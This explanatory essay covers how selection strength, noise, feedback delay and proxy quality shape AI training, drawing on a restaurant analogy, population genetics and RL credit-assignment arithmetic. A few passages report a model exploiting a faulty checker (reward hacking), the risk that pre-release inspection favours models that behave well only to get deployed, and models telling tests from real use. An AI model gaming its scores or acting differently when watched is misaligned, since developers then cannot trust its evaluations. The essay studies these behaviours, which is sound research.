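# Selection pressure and feedback lag in training and deploying powerful AI systems

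## What selection and feedback are, and where they act on AI systems

Selection is a process that keeps, copies or strengthens some variants more than others because of how they performed. Natural selection is the most familiar example, but recipes, business practices and the behaviour of AI systems in training go through a similar process. Selection depends on feedback, which is information about how each variant performed, and it can shape only what that feedback covers. If the feedback is weak, late or about the wrong thing, selection may be slow, stop too soon, or settle on whatever looked good early. This matters for AI because developers get the behaviour they want from modern systems largely by training, scoring and choosing, rather than by specifying it by hand.

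A restaurant owner has a simpler version of the same problem. She knows by midnight which dishes sold, but it will take her three years to find out whether her regulars stay that long, and she will have changed the menu many times by then.

### Selection and foresight

The owner can improve her menu by selection or by foresight. Using selection, she can offer ten dishes and drop the ones that don't sell. Foresight means that an agent predicts results before acting. For example, she can reason that the office block next door is about to close and the lunch trade will collapse, so she should stop serving lunch now. *Optimisation*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, illustrates the difference with two examples. Bacteria that develop resistance to antibiotics are products of selection, while a hacker who works out how to get into a secure system is using prediction.

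Someone who knows why a method works can often adapt it when conditions change. But selection shows only that a trait worked in the conditions that favoured it, not why it worked. Selection can also produce results that nobody intended. A restaurant may keep a salty soup on the menu for years because it leads customers to buy more beer, even if nobody there has noticed the connection.

Abram Demski drew a related distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can try an option, see its score and try another, and only the final choice counts. A controller (his example is a heat-seeking missile) follows a single path and learns the full result too late to change it. Demski also noted that a search becomes pure control as the resources needed to evaluate each option go to infinity, because the searcher then has to produce one option and try to make it good. A very long delay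 has much the same effect. An owner who needs ten years to judge a dish can't try each recipe in the cookbook, so she has to predict the results or judge by something quicker.

Most real optimisers mix the two. A chess program searches through many possible moves to play one game well. Companies routinely solve logistics problems with millions of variables, as Gwern Branwen points out in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, but they do so in a market where some grow and others fail.

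People dispute whether training a neural network counts as selection. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates how to change each of the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce its error. A commenter on *Optimisation* objected that this involves no pool of candidates and no competition. Another replied that one can view each step as a choice among all the small steps available. The objection seems strongest for the early stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It is weaker for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model acts, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a common version of RL, the model produces a pool of candidates by attempting the same problem several times, and the training software strengthens whatever led to the above-average attempts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues,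 2026) showed that this procedure follows an equation closely related to the one biologists use for competing types in a population.

It is harder to say what competes inside the network. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris treat the variants as "cognitive patterns", computations within the model that influence its actions and gain influence when those actions score well. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that this omits an important factor, the effect of an AI's own reflection and deliberation on its motivations. So the AI's foresight, as well as the developer's, may shape those motivations.

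### Five properties of a feedback signal

The strength of selection is how much a difference in performance changes a variant's probability of being kept, relative to random effects. A restaurant owner who drops her worst-selling dish every month applies strong selection to the menu. If she instead keeps whatever her mother used to cook, sales hardly matter and the menu changes mostly by accident, which biologists call drift.

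The resolution of feedback is the number of separate verdicts it contains. A restaurant's till can print a total for the night or a count for each dish. The total is coarse feedback because it judges all the night's actions together. After a good night, the owner can't tell from it whether the soup, the new waiter or the football match down the road raised sales. Machine-learning researchers call working out which actions led to a result credit assignment. It gets harder as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents that carry out long tasks, found that a single pass-or-fail verdict becomes less informative as the number of steps grows.

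Feedback lag, or delay, is the time between an action and the arrival of information about its result. One can also measure it by the number of decisions made in the meantime, which is often more useful. A three-year lag matters little to a restaurant owner who changes nothing while she waits. If she rewrites the menu every month, she will have written thirty-six menus by the time she learns that her regulars have left, and any of them could be the reason.

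Noise is random error in the signal. Suppose a better soup would raise the share of guests who order it from 20% to 25%. With sixty guests a night, that is fifteen bowls instead of twelve, but the count typically varies by about three bowls from night to night, so the owner can learn almost nothing from one evening. Over thirty evenings, the gap grows to ninety bowls, while the total typically varies by under twenty. Because of the noise, she has to wait a month to be fairly sure that the new soup sells better.

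The last property is how closely the feedback tracks the outcome wanted. The owner wants a restaurant that people return to, but she acts on tonight's sales. Sales are a proxy, a quantity measured and acted on in place of the outcome wanted. More data reduces noise but doesn't correct a misleading proxy. If the salty soup sells well but slowly puts the regulars off, thirty evenings of sales data will only make her more confident in the wrong soup.

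These properties tend to trade off against one another. Sales per dish give the owner quick, detailed feedback, but they don't closely measure what she wants. The loyalty of regulars is a closer measure, but it takes longer to see and reflects everything she did together. Engineers at Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, face the same tradeoff with their coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training it on users' reactions, which usually arrive within an hour of a suggested edit but are noisy enough to need large batches. They expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but "crisper", because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

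### How developers make an AI model

Pre-training comes first and takes longest. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes it as training a model to predict what comes next, given the opening of a document such as a book, a news article or a piece of code. Feedback at this stage is close to ideal, because the document already contains the next word and each word tests a separate prediction. But the feedback covers only prediction, and a model that predicts documents well is not yet a helpful assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

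Developers then usually train the model to imitate good answers, written by people or by other models, before they turn to reinforcement learning. In one form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences. The second model then scores the first model's answers. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a statistical problem of inferring a hidden reward from preferences that are noisy and differ between people. People's stated preferences may not match what is good for them, and the scoring model may mispredict those preferences, so the score is an indirect measure of what people want.

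In the other main form, a program does the scoring. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, describes the difference as learning taste from a trained judge versus learning judgement from a program. Programs also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit of mathematics checkers in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the official one. The score is often an outcome reward, which is a single number for a whole attempt, or "episode", regardless of how many steps it contained. The alternative is to use process rewards, which score intermediate steps.

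Testing comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong, lists the tests a candidate model goes through: standard question sets, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and finally a trial with a small number of users. It describes the question sets as a proxy for usefulness. Performance in such tests does not reliably predict performance in real use, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

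After release, developers collect users' reactions, fix what they can and train again. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It began withdrawing the faulty update within four days of starting to release it.

### Three levels of selection

Selection acts on AI systems at three levels, on very different clocks.

Selection and feedback act fastest on a model's weights. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports an RL run on long tasks in a simulated world of apps. Each update drew on 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks and took 28 minutes on average, so the run made 90 updates in 42 hours. At this level, variants are plentiful and easy to produce. In the restaurant, the equivalent is a cook adjusting the seasoning between pots.

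Above that, developers choose among candidate models, typically over days to months. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented model, reports about 47 days of pre-training and nine of later stages. The developers ran each later stage several times with different settings, and they also used test results to choose between versions partway through. Cursor has written that most other providers give users a new model only every few months, but Jackson and colleagues can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours, which nearly merges this level with the one below.

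A developer choosing between candidate models can use information that played no part in training, so a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks may score very well on them and still fail inspection. But inspection is also a form of selection, and Mallen and Shlegeris point out that it can favour a model that behaves well in order to get released, if the developer can't tell it from one that behaves well without that motive. This concern has some support, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

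Selection is slowest when customers and investors choose among developers. Customers can switch within months, while investors may wait years to learn whether they backed the right company. There are also few developers to choose from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Only twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, which gives a rough idea of the field's size. Economists use the term market selection for the process by which firms grow or decline according to their results, and they have long argued over how well it works. In the restaurant example, this is the level where diners and the bank decide whether the place stays open.

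Selection at one level can conflict with selection at another. Training may reward an answer that a tester would reject, and a tester's caution may lose the company a customer. The slow levels also affect the fast ones, because a company short of time or money can do less to check its scores.

### Slower, or somewhere else

Poor feedback can lower the rate at which an optimiser improves, or it can change the optimiser's fate, meaning where it ends up. Rad and colleagues, who named their paper after this distinction, modelled RL with a faulty checker. For one kind of fault, the outcome in their model depends on the share of correct answers the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. A checker that passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones scores 0.5. While this score stays above zero, training heads for the same final accuracy as it would with a perfect checker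 but takes longer. At zero the trained model drifts, and below zero it gets steadily worse. When the researchers trained a small language model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted scores, the switch from improvement to decline came where the theory predicted.

That result assumes random errors. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. In one experiment, a checker wrongly passed any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Random errors can also do harm. One model collapsed when 30% of its scores were flipped, although the simple theory predicts only slower progress at that level. When the amount of training is fixed in advance, as it often is for developers with release dates, random errors also lower final accuracy, because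 the model learns more slowly and training ends before it can catch up.

None of this shows what delay does, because in these experiments each attempt is scored immediately, whether or not the score is right. Like random noise, late feedback might only slow improvement. The restaurant owner does eventually learn whether her regulars keep coming back, but during the three years she waits, she adjusts her menu according to each night's sales. If sales and loyalty mostly agree, the delay does little harm. If they don't, she may spend those years perfecting a menu that drives her regulars away. The question for AI training, and for competition between developers, is when poor feedback only slows optimisation and when it leads to a different outcome.

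## How much a selection process can build

Even when feedback is prompt and accurate, selection can achieve only a limited amount in a given time. Population geneticists have studied this limit for about a century, and most of the mathematics below is theirs. Some of it also explains why stronger selection can give worse results.

### The Price equation

Suppose half the restaurants in a town use one onion soup recipe, half use another, and cooks copy recipes from one another. After a year, the first recipe is used by 1.02 restaurants for every one that used it at the start, and the second by 0.98. The first recipe's share has then risen from 0.50 to 0.51.

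The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, gives this change for any trait and any number of types. Write q for a type's share of the population, z for its value of the trait, and w for its relative fitness, which is the number of copies it leaves divided by the population average. Dividing by the average means that w itself averages 1. A type with share q now will have share qw in the next generation, so the trait's new average is E[wz], where E stands for the average over the present population. The old average was E[z]. Since E[w] is 1, the difference between them equals E[wz] − E[w]E[z], which is the definition of a covariance:

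change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)

For the soups, let z be 1 for the first recipe and 0 for the second. Then E[wz] is half of 1.02, which is 0.51, and E[z] is 0.50, so the covariance is 0.01, as before.

Selection therefore changes a trait only to the extent that the trait and success vary together. If every restaurant serves the same soup, the covariance is zero, however bad the soup is. The trait doesn't have to cause the success. If the cooks who make the first soup happen to have better locations, their soup will spread anyway.

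Imperfect copying adds a second term. If a type's copies differ from it by d on average, the equation becomes:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E[wd]

Suppose 2% of the cooks who copy the first recipe make the second by mistake. The new term is then 0.5 × 1.02 × −0.02, or −0.0102, which slightly more than cancels the gain of 0.01. Selection is as strong as before, but the better soup no longer spreads. Companies copy their methods far less exactly than organisms copy their genes, which is one reason people dispute whether corporations evolve.

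### Why small advantages get lost

The Price equation as worked above leaves out chance. A new variant usually starts as a single copy, which can easily die out. Suppose the number of copies it leaves follows a Poisson distribution (the usual assumption) with a mean of 1.02. The probability that it leaves none in the first generation is about 36%, only slightly lower than the 37% for a variant with no advantage.

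J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a single copy of a variant with a small advantage s has a probability of only about 2s of taking over a large population, which biologists call its fixation probability. To derive this, let p be the probability that the descendants of one copy never die out. They die out if every copy in the next generation fails to found a lasting line. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 + s, this happens with probability e^(−(1+s)p). So 1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p), and for small s the solution is p ≈ 2s. A variant with a 2% advantage therefore has about a 4% chance of taking over, so about 24 out of 25 such improvements disappear.

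A variant with no advantage can also take over by luck, with probability 1/N in a population of N, because each current copy is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones. Selection makes a clear difference only when 2s is well above 1/N, where s is the variant's advantage. In a population of a million, an advantage of one in ten thousand raises the probability from 0.0001% to 0.02%, a factor of 200. In a population of a hundred, the same advantage raises it from 1% to about 1.01%.

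For real populations, biologists replace N with the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much influence as it does in the real one. It is usually far below the headcount. Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, use figures of about 10,000 for humans and 400 million for the bacterium *E. coli*. If a mutation's advantage is below roughly one over the effective population size, whether it spreads is decided almost entirely by chance. The point at which selection stops making progress for this reason is called the drift barrier. Lynch and Menor (2025) explain in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* that selection can act on a mutation in one lineage but effectively can't act on the same mutation in another, only because the second population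 is too small.

### The evidence from mutation rates

Biologists have tested this idea mostly on the mutation rate, which also evolves. Mutations do more harm than good on average, so selection should keep lowering the rate. But each further cut brings a smaller benefit, and according to the drift-barrier hypothesis, the rate stops falling when that benefit becomes too small for selection to act on. Selection can act on smaller benefits in species with larger effective populations, so those species should have lower mutation rates.

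*The divergence of mutation rates and spectra across the Tree of Life* reports that mutation rates span three orders of magnitude and fall with effective population size within all the major groups of organisms. Lynch and Menor use a relationship in which the rate varies with about the −0.76 power of population size, so a tenfold larger population goes with a rate nearly six times lower.

Among more closely related species the pattern is much weaker. Bergeron, Besenbacher and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of the germline mutation rate across vertebrates*, sequenced 151 mother-father-offspring trios from 68 species. Mutation rates per generation varied up to 40-fold. They were lower in species with larger effective populations, but effective population size accounted for only about 8% of the variation (31% among mammals). Species with large populations also tend to have shorter generations,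 which leave less time for mutations to build up. Bergeron and colleagues acknowledge that this could produce the association by itself.

De Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?*, are struck by how little mutation rates vary. After excluding species with fewer than five family trios, which removes some of the noisiest estimates, they found that animals' rates per generation lie within roughly one order of magnitude, although generation times differ a thousandfold. They doubt that the drift barrier explains the differences within mammals, or even within vertebrates. One possible repair to the theory is to consider gene variants that add mutations every year instead of every generation. Such a variant does more damage in a long-lived species, so selection against it is stronger there, which offsets the effect of the smaller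 population. *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* develops a model of this kind.

Liu and Zhang go further and reject the hypothesis. They reasoned that if selection had already pushed yeast's mutation rate as low as it could, random damage to the genome should nearly always raise the rate. They grew 96 lines of yeast for about 1,500 generations, repeatedly restarting each line from a single cell so that selection had little effect. They had removed a DNA-repair gene to make mutations accumulate faster, and they put it back before measuring the mutation rate. Of the 44 lines in their main comparison, 19 had a significantly higher rate than the original strain, but 13 had a significantly lower one, and in ten of those the rate had at least halved. Deleting a single gene, *PSP2*, cut the rate by 42%. They estimate that yeast's mutation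 rate is more than 3,000 times its drift barrier, and they think something else keeps it that high, most likely the extra time and energy needed to copy DNA more accurately.

*Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum in response to environmental and population-genetic challenges* also found experimentally that mutation rates can evolve quickly in both directions, but still considers the drift barrier the best explanation of the pattern across species. Some of the experimental populations lacked a repair system, so they had more room to improve than ordinary ones. *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, a review by Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, calls the drift barrier the dominant theory but says that it leaves a substantial part of the variation unexplained and that confounding factors are hard to rule out.

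Researchers in this dispute agree that chance overwhelms small enough advantages, but they disagree about whether mutation rates have fallen as far as chance allows. Liu and Zhang's experiment seems to be the most direct evidence, and it suggests that yeast's mutation rate has not. A trait may stop improving because any further gain would be too small for selection to act on, or because the drawbacks of improving further would outweigh the benefits.

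### Counting selection in bits

The fixation probability describes one variant at a time. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure what selection achieves across a whole genome in bits. They compare the outcomes evolution would produce over many runs from the same start, with and without selection. The more the two sets of outcomes differ, the more information selection has put into the population. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. If a site has two equally likely variants without selection, and selection always produces the same one, selection has added one bit. If all four DNA letters are equally likely without selection, always producing the same one adds two bits. Shifting the odds between two variants from 50:50 to 60:40 adds only about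 0.03 bits.

They proved a limit on how fast this information can build up. In a population of N that reproduces asexually:

information gained per generation ≤ N × C

C measures how much fitness varies within the population. It is the average of w log₂ w, where w is relative fitness, and when selection is weak it is about 0.72 times the variance of w. (If each offspring has two selected parents, the limit doubles.) The two soups have a fitness variance of 0.0004, which makes C about 0.0003 bits. With 1,000 restaurants in the town, selection can add at most about 0.3 bits a year.

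Hledík and colleagues treat C as the cost of selection, because greater variation in fitness requires some individuals to have many more offspring than others, and no organism can have unlimited offspring. Earlier theorists had concluded that the gain could never exceed this cost. The new limit is N times higher. With an effective population of 10,000 and modest variation in fitness, it would in principle allow selection to specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains.

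The strength of selection determines how close a population gets to the limit. Very weak selection can gain up to N bits per unit of cost, while the strongest possible selection gains one. Consider a new variant with a single carrier in a population of 100. The only way to guarantee that the variant takes over is to let nobody else reproduce. This gains log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, at a cost of 6.6. The variant takes over in one generation, which would almost never happen by chance, but the speed adds nothing to the final result. Much of the cost of strong selection comes from changing the route the population takes to that result.

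Hledík and colleagues simulated how much weak selection can maintain. They gave 40 individuals 1,000 sites each, with a good and a bad variant at every site, and made each good variant worth an advantage of 1%. Each advantage was below the drift barrier of one over the population size, or 2.5%. Selection achieved little at any single site, about 0.09 bits, which corresponds to finding the good variant roughly two-thirds of the time instead of half. Across all the sites this added up to 88 bits, and individuals had far more good variants than chance could plausibly have given them. This required little variation in fitness. The variance of relative fitness was 0.0017, so individuals typically differed from the average by about 4%.

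Weak selection can't reliably determine any one detail, but it can shift a thousand details slightly in the right direction, and a trait that depends on all of them will change a great deal. This works best when sexual reproduction reshuffles the sites in the genome. Without reshuffling, a good variant often disappears because it shares a genome with bad ones, and the simulated populations held less information for the same amount of selection.

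The strength of selection that needs the least variation in fitness per bit of information isn't necessarily the fastest, and a breeder or programmer in a hurry may have good reason to select more strongly. For a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds candidate solutions to a problem, Hledík and colleagues note that another natural measure of the resources used is the number of candidates tested. Even by that measure, they say, selecting too hard gives a larger immediate gain but a smaller one in the long run, because it uses up the variety that later selection depends on.

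### When selecting harder fails

Losing variety is one way for strong selection to fail. Another is that the score contains luck. Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then the expected true value of a candidate, given its score, is:

expected value = average + h × (score − average)

Here h is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. If value and noise vary equally, h is one half, and half of any candidate's apparent advantage is real. Breeders call this fraction heritability. Lynch (2018), in *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, sets out their equation, in which offspring keep only that fraction of their selected parents' advantage. He gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for heritability.

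With noise of this kind, selecting harder still produces a better winner, but the score overstates its quality by more. Suppose true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of one point. The best scorer out of 100 candidates will score about 3.5 points above average, and its true quality will be about 1.8 points above average. With 10,000 candidates, those figures rise to about 5.4 and 2.7, so the overstatement grows from about 1.8 points to 2.7.

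This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The problem gets worse when errors are inherited, because, by the Price equation, selection on a score increases anything that varies with the score and that the copies inherit. If a soup sold well because it was salty and salt makes people buy beer, the salt is in the recipe, and every round of selection favours it again. An error caused by a football match, by contrast, won't recur in next month's sales.

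In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) model 50 firms, each with a skill level of either 1 (high) or 0 (low), with equal probability. A firm's performance is its skill plus a random amount of luck that stays fixed for life. Each period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%. If luck follows a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. If it follows a long-tailed distribution, where extreme values are much more common, the share rises at first and then falls back towards one half. In that case, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

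This happens because the standard for survival keeps rising. A firm needs only moderate luck to pass a moderate threshold, and one point of skill helps it a lot. Passing an extreme threshold takes extreme luck. If the distribution of luck has a long tail, a firm lucky enough to come within a point of that threshold would probably have passed it without the extra point of skill, so skill makes almost no difference. The table shows the share of skilled firms among those whose performance exceeds a given threshold, calculated from the model's assumptions. The long-tailed case is Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which Denrell and colleagues used in their simulations.

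| Performance above | Normal luck | Long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

The result depends on luck persisting. Denrell and colleagues proved that the share of skilled firms always rises when firms draw new luck every period, whatever continuous distribution the luck comes from. Each period is then a separate test, and the early, moderate tests are still informative about skill. But the share can fall even when luck isn't constant, as it did in simulations where each period's luck added to the last, provided enough firms left each time.

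The decline in the share of skilled firms also depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. A log-normal or Pareto distribution, both common models of wealth and firm size, will produce the decline, but a normal or uniform one won't. Survival must also depend on how firms perform relative to each other, because the share of skilled firms never falls if they only need to exceed a fixed standard.

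Within those limits the result is fairly robust. It holds when new firms usually copy survivors' skill, and when no firms leave but good performers grow at the expense of bad ones. If selection is loose enough that even good performers often fail, the share of skilled firms levels off instead of falling.

Average performance rises throughout, so someone who watched only performance would see nothing wrong. An investor who cares only about returns might not mind, since the surviving firms do perform well. But anyone who copies the survivors' methods loses out, because copying the methods doesn't reproduce the luck. Denrell and colleagues call their model a toy, and it shows that selection can fail in this way, but not how often it does.

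### What carries over to training a neural network

Gradient descent doesn't select from a pool of rival models or rely on better variants arising by chance, so some of these results apply to it better than others.

The Price equation carries over well to reinforcement learning. In the basic form of RL, the expected change to the weights is a covariance, taken across attempts, between an attempt's score and the direction the weights would have to move to make that attempt more likely. Selection again requires variation. If a model attempts a problem eight times and every attempt gets the same score, the covariance is zero, and a method that compares attempts with their average learns nothing from that problem. Imperfect copying has a rough counterpart too. All of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so strengthening one answer can change others that nobody scored.

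Selection also moves a population up a slope, much as gradient-based training does with a model. Lynch shows that if a trait is normally distributed, selection changes its average by the amount of heritable variation times the slope of the logarithm of average fitness. But selection can follow this slope only by acting on variants that differ in how well they succeed. Pre-training uses calculus to compute the slope for billions of weights at once from a single model, without any variants.

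The limit of N × C doesn't apply to a neural network's weights, because Hledík and colleagues derived it by comparing selection with random copying in a population of N, and weight updates don't involve that copying. RL has a different limit, which depends on how much information the score for one episode contains. Their finding that weak selection on many sites is efficient isn't proven for neural networks either, but it is a useful comparison for a process that makes tiny changes to a very large number of weights.

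A neural network also has no drift barrier in the strict sense. Unlike a new mutation, a small improvement to the weights isn't a single copy that can die out, and a small but consistent gradient can add up over many updates even when noise hides it in each one. But RL does have trouble with rare behaviour, because it can strengthen only what the model tries. The run in *Explore More, Drift Less* used 2,880 attempts per update. A useful behaviour that occurred once in 10,000 attempts would have appeared in only about a quarter of the updates, and training might make it even rarer before it had received much reward.

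The results on noisy scores apply most directly when a developer compares finished models and keeps the best. The winner's score will overstate its quality, and by more when there were more candidates. If some models have seen the test questions in training, their advantage persists however often the developer repeats the test, and it may be very large. Luck must have the same two properties in Denrell's model. Retesting on new questions removes the advantage, much as drawing new luck does in the model, but it doesn't help if the scoring rule itself is wrong.

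A wrong scoring rule can do more damage in training than in Denrell's model, where each firm's luck is fixed and selection can only choose among firms with different amounts of it. In training, weight updates can make the error larger. Gupta and Joshi's faulty checker, for example, passed every attempt that contained the word "python". A few such attempts were enough for training to increase the model's use of the word, even without an unusual tendency to use it at the start.

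## Learning from a reward that arrives only at the end

A model may take thousands of actions on a task before a program marks the result as a pass or a fail. The standard training methods then strengthen or weaken every action in the attempt by the same amount, whether or not it helped, so it takes a large number of attempts to separate the useful actions from the rest. This works well on short tasks but quickly becomes inefficient on long ones.

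### Policy gradients

In RL, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens (words or parts of words), which can form larger steps such as a web search. Policy-gradient methods adjust the model's weights in the direction that raises the average reward.

Write P for the probability that the model produces a particular attempt, and R for the reward that the attempt earns. The average reward is the sum of P × R over every possible attempt. There are far too many possible attempts to add up, but the software can estimate the slope of the sum from a sample. By a standard rule of calculus, the slope of P is P times the slope of log P, so:

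slope of average reward = E[R × slope of log P]

E is now the average over attempts the model makes. The software runs the model many times, multiplies each attempt's reward by the change in the weights that would make that attempt more likely, and averages the results.

An attempt's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions, and the log of a product is a sum. If π(a) is the probability that the model gave to action a, an attempt with T actions contributes:

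R × [slope of log π(a₁) + slope of log π(a₂) + … + slope of log π(a_T)]

The environment's responses also affect P, but they don't depend on the weights, so they drop out of the gradient. R multiplies the whole bracket, so if the only score comes at the end, every action gets the same credit, whether it solved the problem or nearly ruined the attempt.

With rewards of 1 and 0, this rule would strengthen everything in a successful attempt and ignore failed ones. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. This makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value, because making some attempts more likely must make others less likely, so the slopes of log P average to zero.

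A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SHARPO*, give its formula, which leaves out only a tiny constant here:

advantage = (attempt's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The success has an advantage of about +3.9, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. The software applies each attempt's advantage to every token in that attempt and limits how far a single update can change any token's probability.

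Du and colleagues describe a shopping agent that finds a suitable product but selects the wrong option and fails. GRPO discourages the good search along with the bad choice. In another attempt, it may encourage a pointless search because the purchase happened to go well. These errors tend to cancel out because useful actions occur more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, but this takes many attempts.

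### Why long tasks are harder

Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model gets each one right with probability 0.9, and one wrong step makes the attempt fail. The model gets all 50 right with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A group of 16 attempts contains a success only about 8% of the time. Otherwise, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing, even though a typical failed attempt got 45 steps right. If a program could score a 10-step segment separately, the model would pass about 35% of the time, and almost every group of 16 would contain both passes and failures.

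*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each of n steps succeeds with probability p and the only reward is for finishing, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update is proportional to p^(n/2). The number of attempts needed for a reliable update grows with the inverse square of that ratio, and therefore exponentially with the length of the task. If p is 0.9, a model needs on average about 194 attempts for one success at 50 steps, and about 38,000 at 100 steps.

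The same arithmetic makes small gains in per-step reliability very valuable. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, it completes about 61% of 50-step attempts, and the final score becomes a useful signal. This helps explain why developers bring a model to a reasonable success rate before they start RL. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes an intermediate "mid-training" stage, in which the model learns by prediction from examples of the kind of work that RL will later reward.

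Real tasks are often more forgiving than this example, because a model may notice a mistake and correct it.

### How many bits are in a pass or a fail

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord quantifies how little a model can learn from a final score by comparing the information available per token in pre-training and in RL.

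In pre-training, each token can provide at most about 16 bits of information, because there are roughly 100,000 possible tokens. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. Once training is well under way, the model can predict the next token from context well enough that seeing it provides only about 3 bits. As a rough check, Ord noted that GPT-4 trained on about 10^13 tokens and its weights can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, which also comes to about 3 bits per token.

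A pass-or-fail score provides much less. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information in a pass/fail verdict is highest, at one bit, when the probability of success p is 50%, and falls towards zero as the result becomes predictable. In the 50-step example, a verdict on the whole task provides only about 0.05 bits on average. A success would provide 7.6 bits, but it almost never happens. Separate verdicts on five 10-step segments would provide about 4.7 bits in total, 100 times as much as the single verdict.

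Ord considered 10,000 tokens a reasonable episode length for early reasoning models, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. He guessed that a model would need about a million tokens of output for tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which gives at most a millionth of a bit per token. He estimated the overall loss of information, compared with pre-training, at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

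Ord cautioned that these figures are upper limits and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. A score with more levels could contain more information, although he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. He also pointed out that bits differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always worth knowing, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board usually isn't.

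*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, which describes itself as speculative, gives that last point much more weight. It observes that RL can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in hundreds or thousands of updates, and that large gains sometimes appear within ten. Its explanation is that RL provides few bits but nearly all of them concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in pre-training concern which word comes next and are mostly noise for the purpose of completing the task.

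Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts provides some evidence for this. Imitation gives the model feedback on every token, so by a simple count it provides more bits than RL, yet the essay reports that it works less well. Fu and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model to imitate another model's solutions to mathematics problems. The model did better on the training problems, but its score on the 2025 AIME competition fell from 51% to about 10%. GRPO raised the score to 56%.

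The essay still accepts that RL has few bits to learn from. It concludes that RL can make a small, precise change to a model that is already close to succeeding, but couldn't teach a model language from scratch. Ord's figures therefore seem to be a better guide to how much RL can teach a model than to how useful that learning will be.

### How far RL can scale

A month later, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* turned from theory to performance. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, showed how the model's AIME score rose with more computing power. Using 100 times as much computing power to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL training would need 10,000 times as much computing power to match the gain from 100 times as much for answering.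 Charts for a later model, o3, showed a similar slope.

Developers could afford such increases at first because RL was a tiny part of the cost of training. Ord estimated that they had increased RL about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, a further tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. He expected another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which gains would no longer be cheap.

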